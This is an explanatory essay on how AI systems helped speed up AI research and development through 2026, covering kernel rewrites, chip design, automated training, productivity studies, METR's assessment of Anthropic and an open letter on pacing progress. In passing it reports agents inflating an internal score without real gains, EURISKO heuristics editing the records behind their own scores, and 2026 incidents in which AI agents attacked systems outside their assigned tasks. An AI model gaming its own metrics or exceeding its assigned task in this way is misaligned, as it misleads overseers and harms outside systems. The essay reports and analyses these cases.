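When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it called the model its first that was instrumental in creating itself. Staff had used early versions to debug training, manage deployment and diagnose test results. Engineers do this kind of work with any training run, and OpenAI did not claim that the model had decided how to train itself.

According to OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the kernels that OpenAI uses to run its models for customers, and this and its other kernel improvements cut the total cost of serving those models by 20 per cent. If that figure is right, the same money now buys 1.25 times as much output.

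A rewritten kernel seldom gives exactly the same numbers as the old one. Computers round after each operation, so the result can depend on the order of operations. Suppose a machine keeps three significant figures and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds from left to right, it rounds 100.4 down to 100 both times. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8 and then rounds 100.8 up to 101. Both orders are legitimate, so simply comparing the kernels' outputs cannot always distinguish harmless rounding from a mistake. OpenAI says it has invested heavily in tools for checking kernels, including an open-source one called FpSan.

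GPT-5.6 Sol also improved the small draft model that helps it generate text faster. This technique is called speculative decoding.

1. The draft model guesses the next few tokens, the short pieces of text that language models produce.
2. The main model checks all the guesses in a single pass, which takes much less time than producing the tokens one by one.
3. The system keeps the guesses up to the first one that the main model rejects, and the main model supplies the next token itself.

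If the draft model makes k guesses and the main model accepts each with probability a, independently, the average number of tokens per pass is

(1 − a^(k+1)) / (1 − a).

In a hypothetical case with four guesses and an acceptance rate of 70 per cent, the average is 2.77 tokens. At 80 per cent it is 3.36, or 21 per cent more, before counting the time the draft model takes. OpenAI reports that token generation became more than 15 per cent more efficient after GPT-5.6 Sol designed and ran hundreds of experiments on the draft model's architecture. GPT-5.6 Sol also launched and monitored the draft model's training, and stepped in when hardware failed or the training became unstable.

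Here one model researched and trained another, and the results were scored in a way that is hard to game. The main model still accepts or rejects each drafted token, so a bad draft model wastes time but doesn't make the text worse, provided the checking works properly. As with a faster kernel, this helps build the next model only if OpenAI uses the spare chips for research or training.

All these figures are the company's own. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published the same month, states that no model in the family reaches its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. In OpenAI's judgement, then, a model can rewrite important parts of its own tool chain without reaching the level that would call for extra safeguards against self-improvement.

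### Circuits that a tool can prove equivalent

OpenAI also used its models for hardware design. Engineers describe a digital circuit in code that specifies how values move between its storage elements on each clock tick. Design software translates this code into logic gates and wires. Different code for the same function can produce a circuit that takes up less space or uses less power.

In *Advancing chip design with OpenAI models* (November 2026), OpenAI says it began using a small reasoning model in early 2025 on Jalapeño, its first chip for running AI models. The team estimates that the models' changes reduced the area of logic cells by about 13 per cent in the vector unit and 10 per cent in the matrix unit. One redesigned multiplier took about 15 per cent less area and finished in one clock cycle instead of two. OpenAI says tests of the manufactured chip confirmed the optimisations.

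People might have been able to find the same improvements, but more slowly than the models did. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in October 2025 that the company's experts agreed the improvements were possible but would have needed about a month to find them by hand, according to Exame's *IA da OpenAI encurta semanas de trabalho humano para horas*.

OpenAI claims gains of up to 14 per cent on parts of the upcoming flagship graphics processor from AMD, which makes processors and AI chips. The comparison is with designs that AMD had already heavily optimised. The measure combines power, performance and area, and OpenAI does not explain how it weighted them. OpenAI says this was roughly a year's progress in less than five months. AMD has included some of the changes in a design that it sent for manufacture. OpenAI says AMD also verified single-digit percentage gains on a future CPU.

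Hardwareluxx's *KI optimiert KI-Chips* cautions that the savings apply to individual blocks, so the finished processor will not be 14 per cent faster. If a block takes up 5 per cent of a chip and shrinks by 14 per cent, the chip shrinks by 0.7 per cent. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI helped AMD improve its upcoming flagship GPU design by 14% PPA* points out that it is also unclear whether OpenAI used ordinary versions of its models.

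A rewritten circuit can be checked unusually rigorously. Ordinary testing cannot cover every case. For example, a multiplier with two 32-bit inputs has 2⁶⁴ possible input pairs, which would take about 585 years to test at a billion pairs a second. An equivalence checker instead feeds the same inputs to the old and new circuits, adds a gate that outputs 1 whenever their results differ, and tries to prove that no input can produce a 1. If the new circuit produces its result a cycle earlier, as the redesigned multiplier does, the checker has to allow for the change in timing.

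OpenAI says its model used software from Synopsys, a maker of chip-design tools, to verify that each rewrite for AMD preserved the block's behaviour. OpenAI doesn't name the tool or the method, so outsiders cannot tell whether every check was a complete proof of this kind.

No such proof is available when a model designs something new. OpenAI tested five of its models on two small open-source processors. One task was to speed up the existing design, and the other was to design a processor from written requirements. A design scored zero if it gave wrong outputs in simulation or used more than 16 times the original area. Otherwise, its score depended on how many instructions it could execute per second on programs the models had not seen. With about 112,000 tokens per attempt, all five models did better when they started from written requirements.

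This may reflect the scorer more than the models. OpenAI notes that the requirements let the models omit features of the original processors that contribute little to speed on the test programs, such as performance counters and some instructions. It suggests requiring those features and tightening the limit on area.

The software for the new chip needed kernels too. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reports that, for selected parts of one language model, AI-written code ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as code that experts had already written. The whole model speeds up by less, because those parts account for only some of its running time (Amdahl's law).

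### Faster training code

Jalapeño runs finished models, so it speeds up training only indirectly. Anthropic tests its models on training code by giving them a program that trains a small AI model and asking them to make it run faster. The company reports that Claude made the program about 3 times faster in May 2025 and about 52 times faster in April 2026. A job that took an hour would have taken about 20 minutes with the earlier model's changes and just over a minute with the later one's.

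This is a large improvement at a well-defined engineering task, but a speed-up depends on how slow the original code was. Engineers at a large laboratory have already removed most of the obvious waste from their code, so the result does not mean that Anthropic can train its own models 52 times as fast. For comparison, AlphaEvolve's better kernel reduced Gemini's training time by 1 per cent.

Developers can also check faster training code against a reference, the slow code, because both should produce much the same model. They can train a small model with each and compare the results. A new training method has no such reference, because its purpose is to produce a different model.

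| AI-written product | What developers can compare it with | What can still be wrong when it passes |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler | Another compiler, and programs known to work | Behaviour on code that nobody has tried |
| Port of a program | The old program's tests | Untested behaviour, and faults copied from the original |
| Kernel | A slower kernel, allowing for rounding | Unusual inputs, and small errors that add up |
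| Rewritten circuit | The old circuit, sometimes by proof for every input | Faults in the old circuit |
| Faster training code | The model that the slower code produces | Differences that appear only in longer runs |
| New training method | Nothing with a known right answer; only the finished model's scores | Anything the scores do not measure |

Scores are also noisy, because two training runs with the same method but different random choices produce slightly different models. Suppose the scores of such runs have a standard deviation of 0.01, and a new method improves the average score by 0.01. With n runs of each method, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is 0.01 × √(2/n). The gain is twice that error when n is 8, so confirming this one small improvement takes 16 complete training runs.

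### When the internal score stopped working

Shi, He and colleagues (2026) encountered both problems in *A-Evolve-Training*. Their system at Amazon trained a 30-billion-parameter model without human intervention and finished a point behind the best human entry in a public contest.

In each round, eight agents started from the same training code, which people had checked. One repeated the original method to measure the noise, and the other seven each tried a different kind of change. Another agent then used the results to rewrite the search instructions for the next round. Those instructions could pass on good settings, but every agent still started from the original files.

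An earlier design used specialised agents for data, training and evaluation, each building on the others' work. It failed because unnoticed differences accumulated, and nobody could tell which change caused which result. But Carlini had found specialised agents useful, probably because a broken compiler fails a test within minutes, whereas a training run can take weeks.

The system had two scores, an internal one that it could compute itself and the contest's public leaderboard.

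| Round | Internal score | Leaderboard score |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

In the third round, agents raised the internal score sharply by training the model on equation puzzles, where it had looked weakest. Its internal score on those puzzles rose from about 0.65 to as much as 0.82, but its leaderboard score hardly changed. When an agent reduced the emphasis on these puzzles, the internal score on them fell, but the leaderboard score did not. For the fourth round, the system prompted agents for changes that might lower the internal score while improving the leaderboard score.

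Shi and colleagues overstate the system's independence when they regard this as a discovery. They reason that the system changed what it counted as evidence, but it worked under fixed rules that people had written. Under those rules, the leaderboard score was already decisive and a gap between the two scores was a warning. The system still did something useful by finding the gap and working out what to do about it. But without an outside score, it would have had reason to count the third round as its greatest success.

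The result also comes from a single campaign on one contest. Noise affected the smaller gains, and the system consulted the leaderboard between rounds, so the final score may be slightly inflated. The starting code, written by people, had already reached 0.80. The researchers later ran the system on models with 120 and 550 billion parameters, but had no human results at those sizes for comparison.

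Other groups have tried different ways to handle misleading scores. In *LLM Agents for Automated Post-Training via Structured Recipe Optimization* (2026), agents have to find or create their own training data, and the version that scores best during the search is then evaluated separately. *EvoTrainer* (2026) lets agents revise both the training and the diagnostics they use to judge it. The paper reports a gain of 4.39 points over a human-designed method in a software engineering experiment. Letting agents revise the diagnostics could help catch failures like the one in the third round, but it could also weaken the check, as Lenat found when EURISKO's heuristics could edit the record behind their own scores.

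### Training a model to do the engineering

A-Evolve-Training used existing agents to train a different model. A group from Horizon Research, Frontis.AI and Tsinghua University instead trained a model to be better at machine learning engineering, which it describes in *Frontis-MA1* (2026). The group collected 5,758 tasks in which a program has to learn from data and make predictions, with the correct answers hidden from the model. It then trained a 35-billion-parameter model on four operations:

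- drafting a solution
- improving one
- repairing one that fails
- combining two into a third

The training rewarded programs that scored well when run. At test time, an evolutionary search chose the next operation and which earlier programs to apply it to. The test was 22 data-science competitions, with 12 hours on one consumer graphics card for each.

| Model and search | Share of attempts that would have won a medal |
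|---|---|
| Original model, standard search | 39.39% |
| Trained model, standard search | 60.61% |
| Trained model, enhanced search | 71.21% |
| GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's Codex tool | 68.18% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex | 72.73% |

The first two rows give the cleanest comparison, because only the model changed. Three attempts at each competition gave 66 results, and training raised the number of medals from 26 to 40. A smaller companion model improved by a similar amount. The lead over GPT-5.5 is much less certain, because it is two medals in 66 results and the systems used different search methods.

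The trained model also improved outside competitions, on a set of scientific tasks where the share of its results that matched the best published ones rose from 50 to 70 per cent. *MLExpert* (2026) describes a related approach in which a model first learns general coding and tool use, and is then trained on successful attempts at machine learning problems.

The "1" in Frontis-MA1 stands for its first generation. People designed its training, and the model builds small predictors for set tasks, not its own successor. The group presents this as a step towards recursive self-improvement. To test for recursive self-improvement itself, the group could have the first generation help train a second, then measure whether the second contributes more to training a third than the first did to training the second.

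## 2025–2026: measuring whether AI speeds up its own development

A company would have to run long, expensive experiments to find out whether each generation of its models contributes more to the next than the previous one did. AI companies mostly publish figures that are easier to collect, such as the share of code their models write or how productive their staff feel. These figures can rise a lot without models improving much faster.

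In the earlier example, coding took a quarter of a project's time and AI did 80 per cent of it, so people could work at most 1.25 times as fast. A company's research also depends on chips for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, and the company has no more chips than before, its research speeds up by a factor of the square root of 1.25, or about 1.12. The company also trains its models with more computing power each year. If this accounts for half of the models' usual improvement, they now improve about 1.06 times as fast.

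| Quantity | What it measures | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Code share | Fraction of new code that AI writes | 80% |
| Personal productivity | How much more work each person does | 1.25 times |
| Research speed | How much faster the company finds better methods | 1.12 times |
| Capability growth | How much faster its models improve | 1.06 times |

Capability growth can also rise when the other three stay the same, for instance because the company starts buying chips faster.

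### Developers who felt faster

METR researchers Joel Becker, Nate Rush and colleagues measured individual productivity in a randomised trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 real tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and the researchers randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, most developers used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

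The developers took 19 per cent longer when they used AI. They had expected it to cut the time they needed by 24 per cent, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20 per cent.

This was a small trial of early-2025 tools, and developers who already know a project well have less to gain from help. Its results are weak evidence about programmers in general or later models. But they show that people can be wrong even about whether AI makes them faster or slower, which matters because much of the later evidence is self-reported.

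METR began a larger trial in August 2025 and reported on the new data in February 2026 (METR, 2026). Developers who returned from the first trial now took about 18 per cent less time with AI (confidence interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more). New recruits took about 4 per cent less (from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more). METR thought the true gain was probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30 and 50 per cent of developers said they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they did not want to do them without AI.

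Suppose AI halves the time needed for half of all tasks and makes no difference to the rest, for an average saving of 25 per cent. If developers keep half of the tasks where AI helps out of the trial, only a third of the remaining tasks benefit, and the measured saving is about 17 per cent. Developers who ran several agents at once also found it hard to say how long each task had taken. The follow-up therefore showed that the first result was no longer a good guide to current tools, but it did not produce a reliable estimate to replace it.

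### Eight times the code

AI companies report much larger figures. Anthropic says Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the company's merged code by May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* also reports that each engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years. The company calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

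Thomas Kwa of METR examined what the eightfold increase would mean if each line were as good and as concise as the code people wrote before 2025 (Kwa 2026). On that assumption, every standard economic model he tried implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output. He notes that others at METR disagree.

The effect of extra code on research output depends on the code's quality, as a formula with invented weights illustrates. Suppose research output equals code^(1/3) × other work^(2/3). If other work stays the same, eight times as much code doubles output. But if AI-written code is so repetitive that eight lines do the work of three lines written before AI, output rises by a factor of only 3^(1/3), or about 1.44.

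Anthropic's staff reported being four times as productive with Claude Mythos Preview. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research considered such a large effect very unlikely. Taken literally, the claim means that Anthropic would be just as well off with no AI if all its technical staff worked four times as fast, including in meetings and while thinking.

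By October 2026, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model put the gain at about 12 times on average, twice what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* These figures came from informal Slack polls. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR treated them as very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and one person's gain does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

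### What OpenAI's agents finish

The first of two OpenAI reports on its agents' work, *Research acceleration* (2026), appeared in September and estimated that agents did 3.1 workdays for every day a researcher worked. This figure measures running time, as eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* explains. It is the total hours run by every agent and subagent, divided by eight, so an agent that spends eight hours on a failed experiment contributes a full workday. Fortune (2026), covering the report's release, nevertheless described the figure as "more than three days of research output". OpenAI warned that overall progress would probably not keep pace with such measures.

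By October, the figure had reached 5.7. The median researcher's daily agent use was worth about $2,400 at OpenAI's list prices, up from $1,500 in September, and more than two-thirds of researchers ran at least four agents at once. These figures measure inputs to research, and how often the agents succeed is a better guide to output.

In November, the company's second *Research acceleration* (2026) report gave success rates for tasks that researchers had assigned to agents. Between March and October, the rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. Success rates varied greatly by type of work. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and the Russian site iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских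 задач* (2026) list several of these rates.

| Type of work | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication (broad category) | 69% |
| Analysis (broad category) | 58% |
| Research infrastructure (broad category) | 43% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code to run finished models | 25% |

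Two of the lowest rates are for building parts of the tool chain. GPT-5.6 Sol also did this kind of work when it rewrote kernels, but OpenAI had invested heavily in ways to check the results.

How much time an AI agent saves depends on both its success rate and how long people spend supervising it. Suppose a task would take a researcher three hours. She spends half an hour instructing an agent and checking its work, then does the task herself if the agent fails. At a success rate of 23 per cent, she needs 2.8 hours on average, so she works 1.07 times as fast as she would alone. At 46 per cent, she needs 2.1 hours and works 1.4 times as fast. If instructing and checking take an hour and a half, she needs 3.1 hours even at the higher rate, which is longer than doing the task alone.

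In the September report, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. TechRadar writes that work that seemed finished could still contain mistakes that took people a long time to correct.

### Who had the ideas

OpenAI also asked its staff where the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra came from. Researchers in safety and in post-training, the later stages of training, credited people with all of them, although models had helped carry them out. Pretraining staff said they had developed some ideas jointly with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one said an agent had suggested important ones. Staff generally thought they were still better than AI at choosing what to investigate, but one pretraining researcher was not at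 all sure this would last.

OpenAI asked 101 research staff what they would give up for three months to keep their most advanced coding agents. The median answer was 40 per cent of their team's members or 30 per cent of its computing power. The question was close to the one Cunningham and colleagues had wanted research managers to answer.

If a team with agents and 60 per cent of its members does as much as the full team without agents, the agents multiply the value of its labour by 1/0.6, or about 1.67. This is far below the twelvefold gain in Anthropic's polls. Neither group had tried the alternative it was asked to consider, and the two groups differed in their companies, their models and the questions they answered. Typing a large number into a poll is easy, whereas someone who thinks about losing two colleagues in five has to consider what those colleagues contribute.

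With the weights from the example at the start, a labour gain of 1.67 becomes a gain of about 1.29 in research speed and 1.15 in capability growth. OpenAI's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, iXBT reports, which is about 1.17 times Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year for the industry's best models since late 2024. The close match between 1.15 and 1.17 is partly luck, since the weights were invented and the two trends cover different models and periods. Still, the comparison shows that a large measured change in how people work can go with a modest change in how fast models improve.

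### Research that Claude "leads"

Anthropic has tried to measure autonomy directly with its R&D Automation Index. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company said Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February, though people still supervise this work. Anthropic used its own models to rate how much autonomy Claude had in each piece of work. It acknowledged this as a limitation, since a model may misjudge the same things it does badly.

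Like the share of code, the index measures who does the work. If the 26 per cent also represented 26 per cent of research time, and Claude finished its part instantly, research would run at most 1.35 times as fast. The actual speedup could be larger if Claude now did work that had held everything else up, or smaller if people had handed over tasks they used to skip.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation that Claude will lead Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and come close to automating it by the end of that year. The extrapolation assumes that the rest of the work is no harder to automate than the first quarter of it. OpenAI's figures give some reason to doubt this, because its agents succeeded three times as often at monitoring a training run as at writing the software that runs a model.

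### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed outside study concerns the last of the four quantities. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and examined benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute, headcount, spending on agents, internal surveys and records of autonomous research. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive. METR took no payment but used free access to Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse the data.

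METR measured Anthropic's progress with AECI, the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Their estimate covered only well-specified tasks, and they said they would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. They had not expected so large a change. Research usually gets harder, and progress depends partly on training compute, so a sharp acceleration needs an unusually large increase in something else.

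The confidence interval allows for noise in the scores under one method of analysis. Other reasonable methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The lowest would mean almost no acceleration. Including models from all developers gave 1.4 rather than 1.9, and METR offered two possible explanations. The earlier figures for Anthropic may have been too low, which would make 1.9 an overestimate. Alternatively, other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks than Anthropic does, so including their models could be misleading.

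The estimate also depends on which of Anthropic's own models are included. The technical report for Claude Haiku 5.5 had given an acceleration of 1.7. METR's estimate is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released, three of which finished training between July and October. The latest points strongly affect the slope of a fitted line, and outsiders had no access to the models behind those points.

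### A jump or a steeper slope

The LessWrong user dprkay had Claude redraw METR's graph in several ways and, in *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), suspected that much of the rise was a single jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models. On this reading, the slope also increased at that point to about 1.63 times its earlier value. dprkay accepted that METR's evidence rules out a jump with no change in slope.

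These two accounts are hard to tell apart with only a year of data. On METR's graph, the recent trend is about 29 points a year, which implies about 15 a year before that. A single jump of four points on top of a steady slope of 25 a year would also give 29 points after 12 months. The forecasts for later years differ, because a single jump doesn't repeat every year.

How large the acceleration looks also depends on the starting point. According to Epoch AI, the industry's best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index began growing about 90 per cent faster in April 2024, around the time reasoning models arrived. METR's comparison period begins just before that change, so Anthropic's latest acceleration appears to come on top of an earlier one. But METR also warns that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look faster by comparison.

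### Why METR credited AI

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, because it had seen how much compute Anthropic used in each area. Steady growth in training compute could still have contributed a great deal to progress without making it accelerate. If training compute tripled every year, for example, it would add about seven points a year to the index both before and after October 2025, based on Cunningham and colleagues' estimate of 4.5 points per doubling.

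On these figures, factors other than training compute contributed eight points a year before the change and 22 afterwards. Better methods, more staff, more computing power for experiments and AI assistance could all have contributed to the 22. METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026, perhaps about 80 per cent, but stressed that this was very uncertain. It thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025, when progress first sped up.

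The interviews and surveys were consistent with AI having doubled the pace. Staff said AI mainly assisted researchers and seldom made fully autonomous contributions, although there were signs that this would soon change. Anthropic redacted METR's main reasons for crediting AI, so readers can follow the argument against training compute but have to take the 80 per cent figure largely on trust.

If progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, then without AI Anthropic would have been improving its models at 1.2 times the old rate. AI therefore makes current progress about 1.67 times as fast as it would otherwise be, whereas the factor of two compares current progress with the earlier rate. The 1.67 figure assumes that AI contributed nothing to the earlier rate, and would be somewhat larger if it did.

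### How much faster the researchers would have to be

Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she argues that if AI has doubled overall progress, researchers must be working far more than twice as fast. She works through the example at the start of this section in reverse.

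1. Capability growth comes from training compute and from better methods. If compute grows no faster than before, methods have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast for the total to double. She widens this to 2 to 3 times because nobody knows exactly how much of the acceleration is due to AI.
2. Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and AI speeds up only the labour, the gain in labour has to be the square of the gain in methods, or roughly 4 to 9 times.
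3. Faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes still more labour. Cotra arrives at about 10 times, with a wide margin for error.

She observes that this is close to the twelvefold gain in Anthropic's polls. The agreement is weaker support than it looks, because the answer depends heavily on the second step. If methods improve 2.75 times as fast, labour has to become only about 4 times as productive when it has a weight of 0.7 and experiments 0.3, but about 29 times as productive when the weights are reversed. The polls could be wrong by a similar factor, and METR's first trial showed that even the direction of such an estimate can be wrong.

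A sceptic can argue in reverse that if a tenfold gain in labour is implausible, then either the index exaggerates the acceleration or something other than AI caused more of it. Redwood Research thought even a fourfold gain was implausible a few months earlier. Cotra's reasoning shows that the claims depend on each other, but doesn't settle which of them to give up.

### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic could redact any information in METR's report that was not already public. METR submitted about 100 pages. It says it was free to publish its highest-level conclusions, but that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR could disclose that it had relied on redacted evidence and describe some of it in general terms.

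This matters most for whether the acceleration will continue. METR found no evidence of a shortage of ideas, data, training compute or chips for experiments that would stop further progress within 12 months. But it changed its mind about these bottlenecks several times as it received more information, and it was not confident in its conclusion. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so METR admits that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than it would like.

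Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis in the coming weeks.

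His argument has some force, since describing which methods worked best would help other laboratories use them, but it applies less well to evidence that shows only the rate of progress. In the same period, OpenAI published measurements of its pretraining progress, although its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that they gave competitors a clearer picture of the company's position.

### What Anthropic had said before

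METR also reviewed the risk report Anthropic published in August 2026, along with a private version. It concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" (quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*).

According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the public report said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2", while the central estimate in the private report was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but still considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better. The distinction mattered because Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling as a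 threshold.

In an earlier review, METR agreed with Anthropic's February report that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research, but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and had counted a missing answer as a "no". It had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could automate all of it. METR based its conclusion on other evidence, including its own tests of the model. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's report depended substantially on internal tests and monitoring that the public could not see.

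### Naam's case against the charts

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a November 2026 essay, the technologist and science-fiction writer Ramez Naam argues that forecasters have relied too much on benchmarks. He criticises METR's time horizon, which is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes at a given success rate. In May 2026, METR put the 50 per cent horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. In October, OpenAI's agents completed 46 per cent of real research tasks lasting two to four hours.

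Naam argues that benchmarks favour tasks a machine can mark as right or wrong, that they therefore leave out much of what makes real work difficult, and that this gap is widening. The length of task that OpenAI's agents could complete with an 80 per cent success rate grew much more slowly from June to October than prominent forecasts or an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict. Naam also draws on data from inside Google, but uses little from Anthropic because it has released less detail.

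He is right that a benchmark score is a poor guide to how long an agent can work unsupervised in a company. AECI has a related weakness because it focuses on tasks with checkable answers. Such tasks suit reinforcement learning, so models may have improved more slowly on other tasks. METR lists this focus as one reason it may have overestimated Anthropic's acceleration, and Epoch AI gives a similar warning about the acceleration it found in 2024.

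His claim about slow growth is less well supported. In March, OpenAI's agents completed 23 per cent of tasks lasting two to four hours. By October, they completed 35 per cent of tasks twice as long. If the mix of work had stayed the same, the length of task they could handle at these modest success rates would have more than doubled in seven months. Progress at an 80 per cent success rate could still be slow, because agents may sometimes complete a difficult task long before they can do it reliably.

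The mix of tasks probably changed over time. OpenAI warns that researchers may have assigned different work as the models improved. The success rates would understate the agents' progress if researchers began to hand over harder work, but overstate it if they learned which jobs to keep for themselves.

Naam's evidence is also consistent with METR's main finding. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI that assists researchers, and an assistant that fails half the time can be very useful if its mistakes are quick to spot. His figures are stronger evidence against forecasts in which agents soon run research by themselves, because errors that nobody catches would carry over into the next step.

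### A measure without benchmarks

OpenAI's measurements of pretraining offer one way to avoid questions about which benchmark to use. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, describes Pachocki's proposal that companies compare models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text that it has not seen. If a model gives the correct next tokens probabilities p₁ to pₙ, its perplexity is

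exp(−(ln p₁ + … + ln pₙ)/n).

Lower perplexity is better. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one-quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

OpenAI's perplexity figures changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, then improved quickly from GPT-5.3 onwards. This supports the idea that something sped up in 2026. But models became far more capable during the flat period, through post-training and longer reasoning, so perplexity misses much of what matters. Companies also divide text into tokens differently, so their results are hard to compare. OpenAI had only a small amount of unseen text to test on, and the philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the graph might be an artefact of the measurement.

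### Progress without a control group

METR's first trial could measure the effect of AI because it randomly assigned which tasks developers did with AI. No comparable trial exists for a whole company. METR compared Anthropic with its own past, but much else changed at the company in the same year. METR could check training compute against records, but it is harder to estimate how much progress came from good ideas that somebody would have had anyway.

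Agent use and progress would also rise together even if agents contributed little. Suppose researchers find a training method that produces a better model. The model scores higher on benchmarks, and researchers run more agents because the model is better. Spending on agents and benchmark scores would then rise together, just as they would if agents had found the method.

The same data cannot show whether the acceleration would sustain itself, even if progress was twice as fast as before, because Anthropic's computing power, staff and revenue kept growing throughout the year.

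A company could learn more by withholding its newest agents from randomly chosen teams for a few months, then comparing what each group discovered. The comparison would understate the agents' effect, because teams share code and results, and those without agents would benefit from the others' work. The company would also have to persuade people to take part, which had become difficult even in METR's second trial. The median estimate among OpenAI's staff was that taking the agents away from a team for three months would do as much harm as taking away 40 per cent of its members.

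## 2026: builders call for restraint, and the understanding their conditions require

Months before METR published its estimate, many of the people who build these systems had asked for a way to slow them down. Unlike Good and Minsky, who had warned about machines that nobody could yet build, the people who gave warnings in 2026 were already using AI to develop its successors.

### The letter and Amodei's two essays

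On 28 July 2026, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other laboratories published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Willison reports 1,324 signatories, including OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (Fortune, 2026), and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop such tools. Their reason was that society "may need the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026). Mowshowitz pointed out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

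Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also signed, and he went further in a September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation. His other reason was that summer's security incidents, in which AI agents attacked systems outside their assigned tasks, and after which OpenAI paused some of its training to strengthen its safeguards. He proposed three steps:

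1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators lasting access, much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and the way it trains its models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, and work out how to verify them.

Anthropic committed to the first step, and OpenAI followed. Amodei wanted training to continue, but more slowly. He thought even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if companies used them to make models behave as intended. Slowing down had made little sense to him in 2023, because the models of that time were too limited for researchers to learn from them how later ones might fail.

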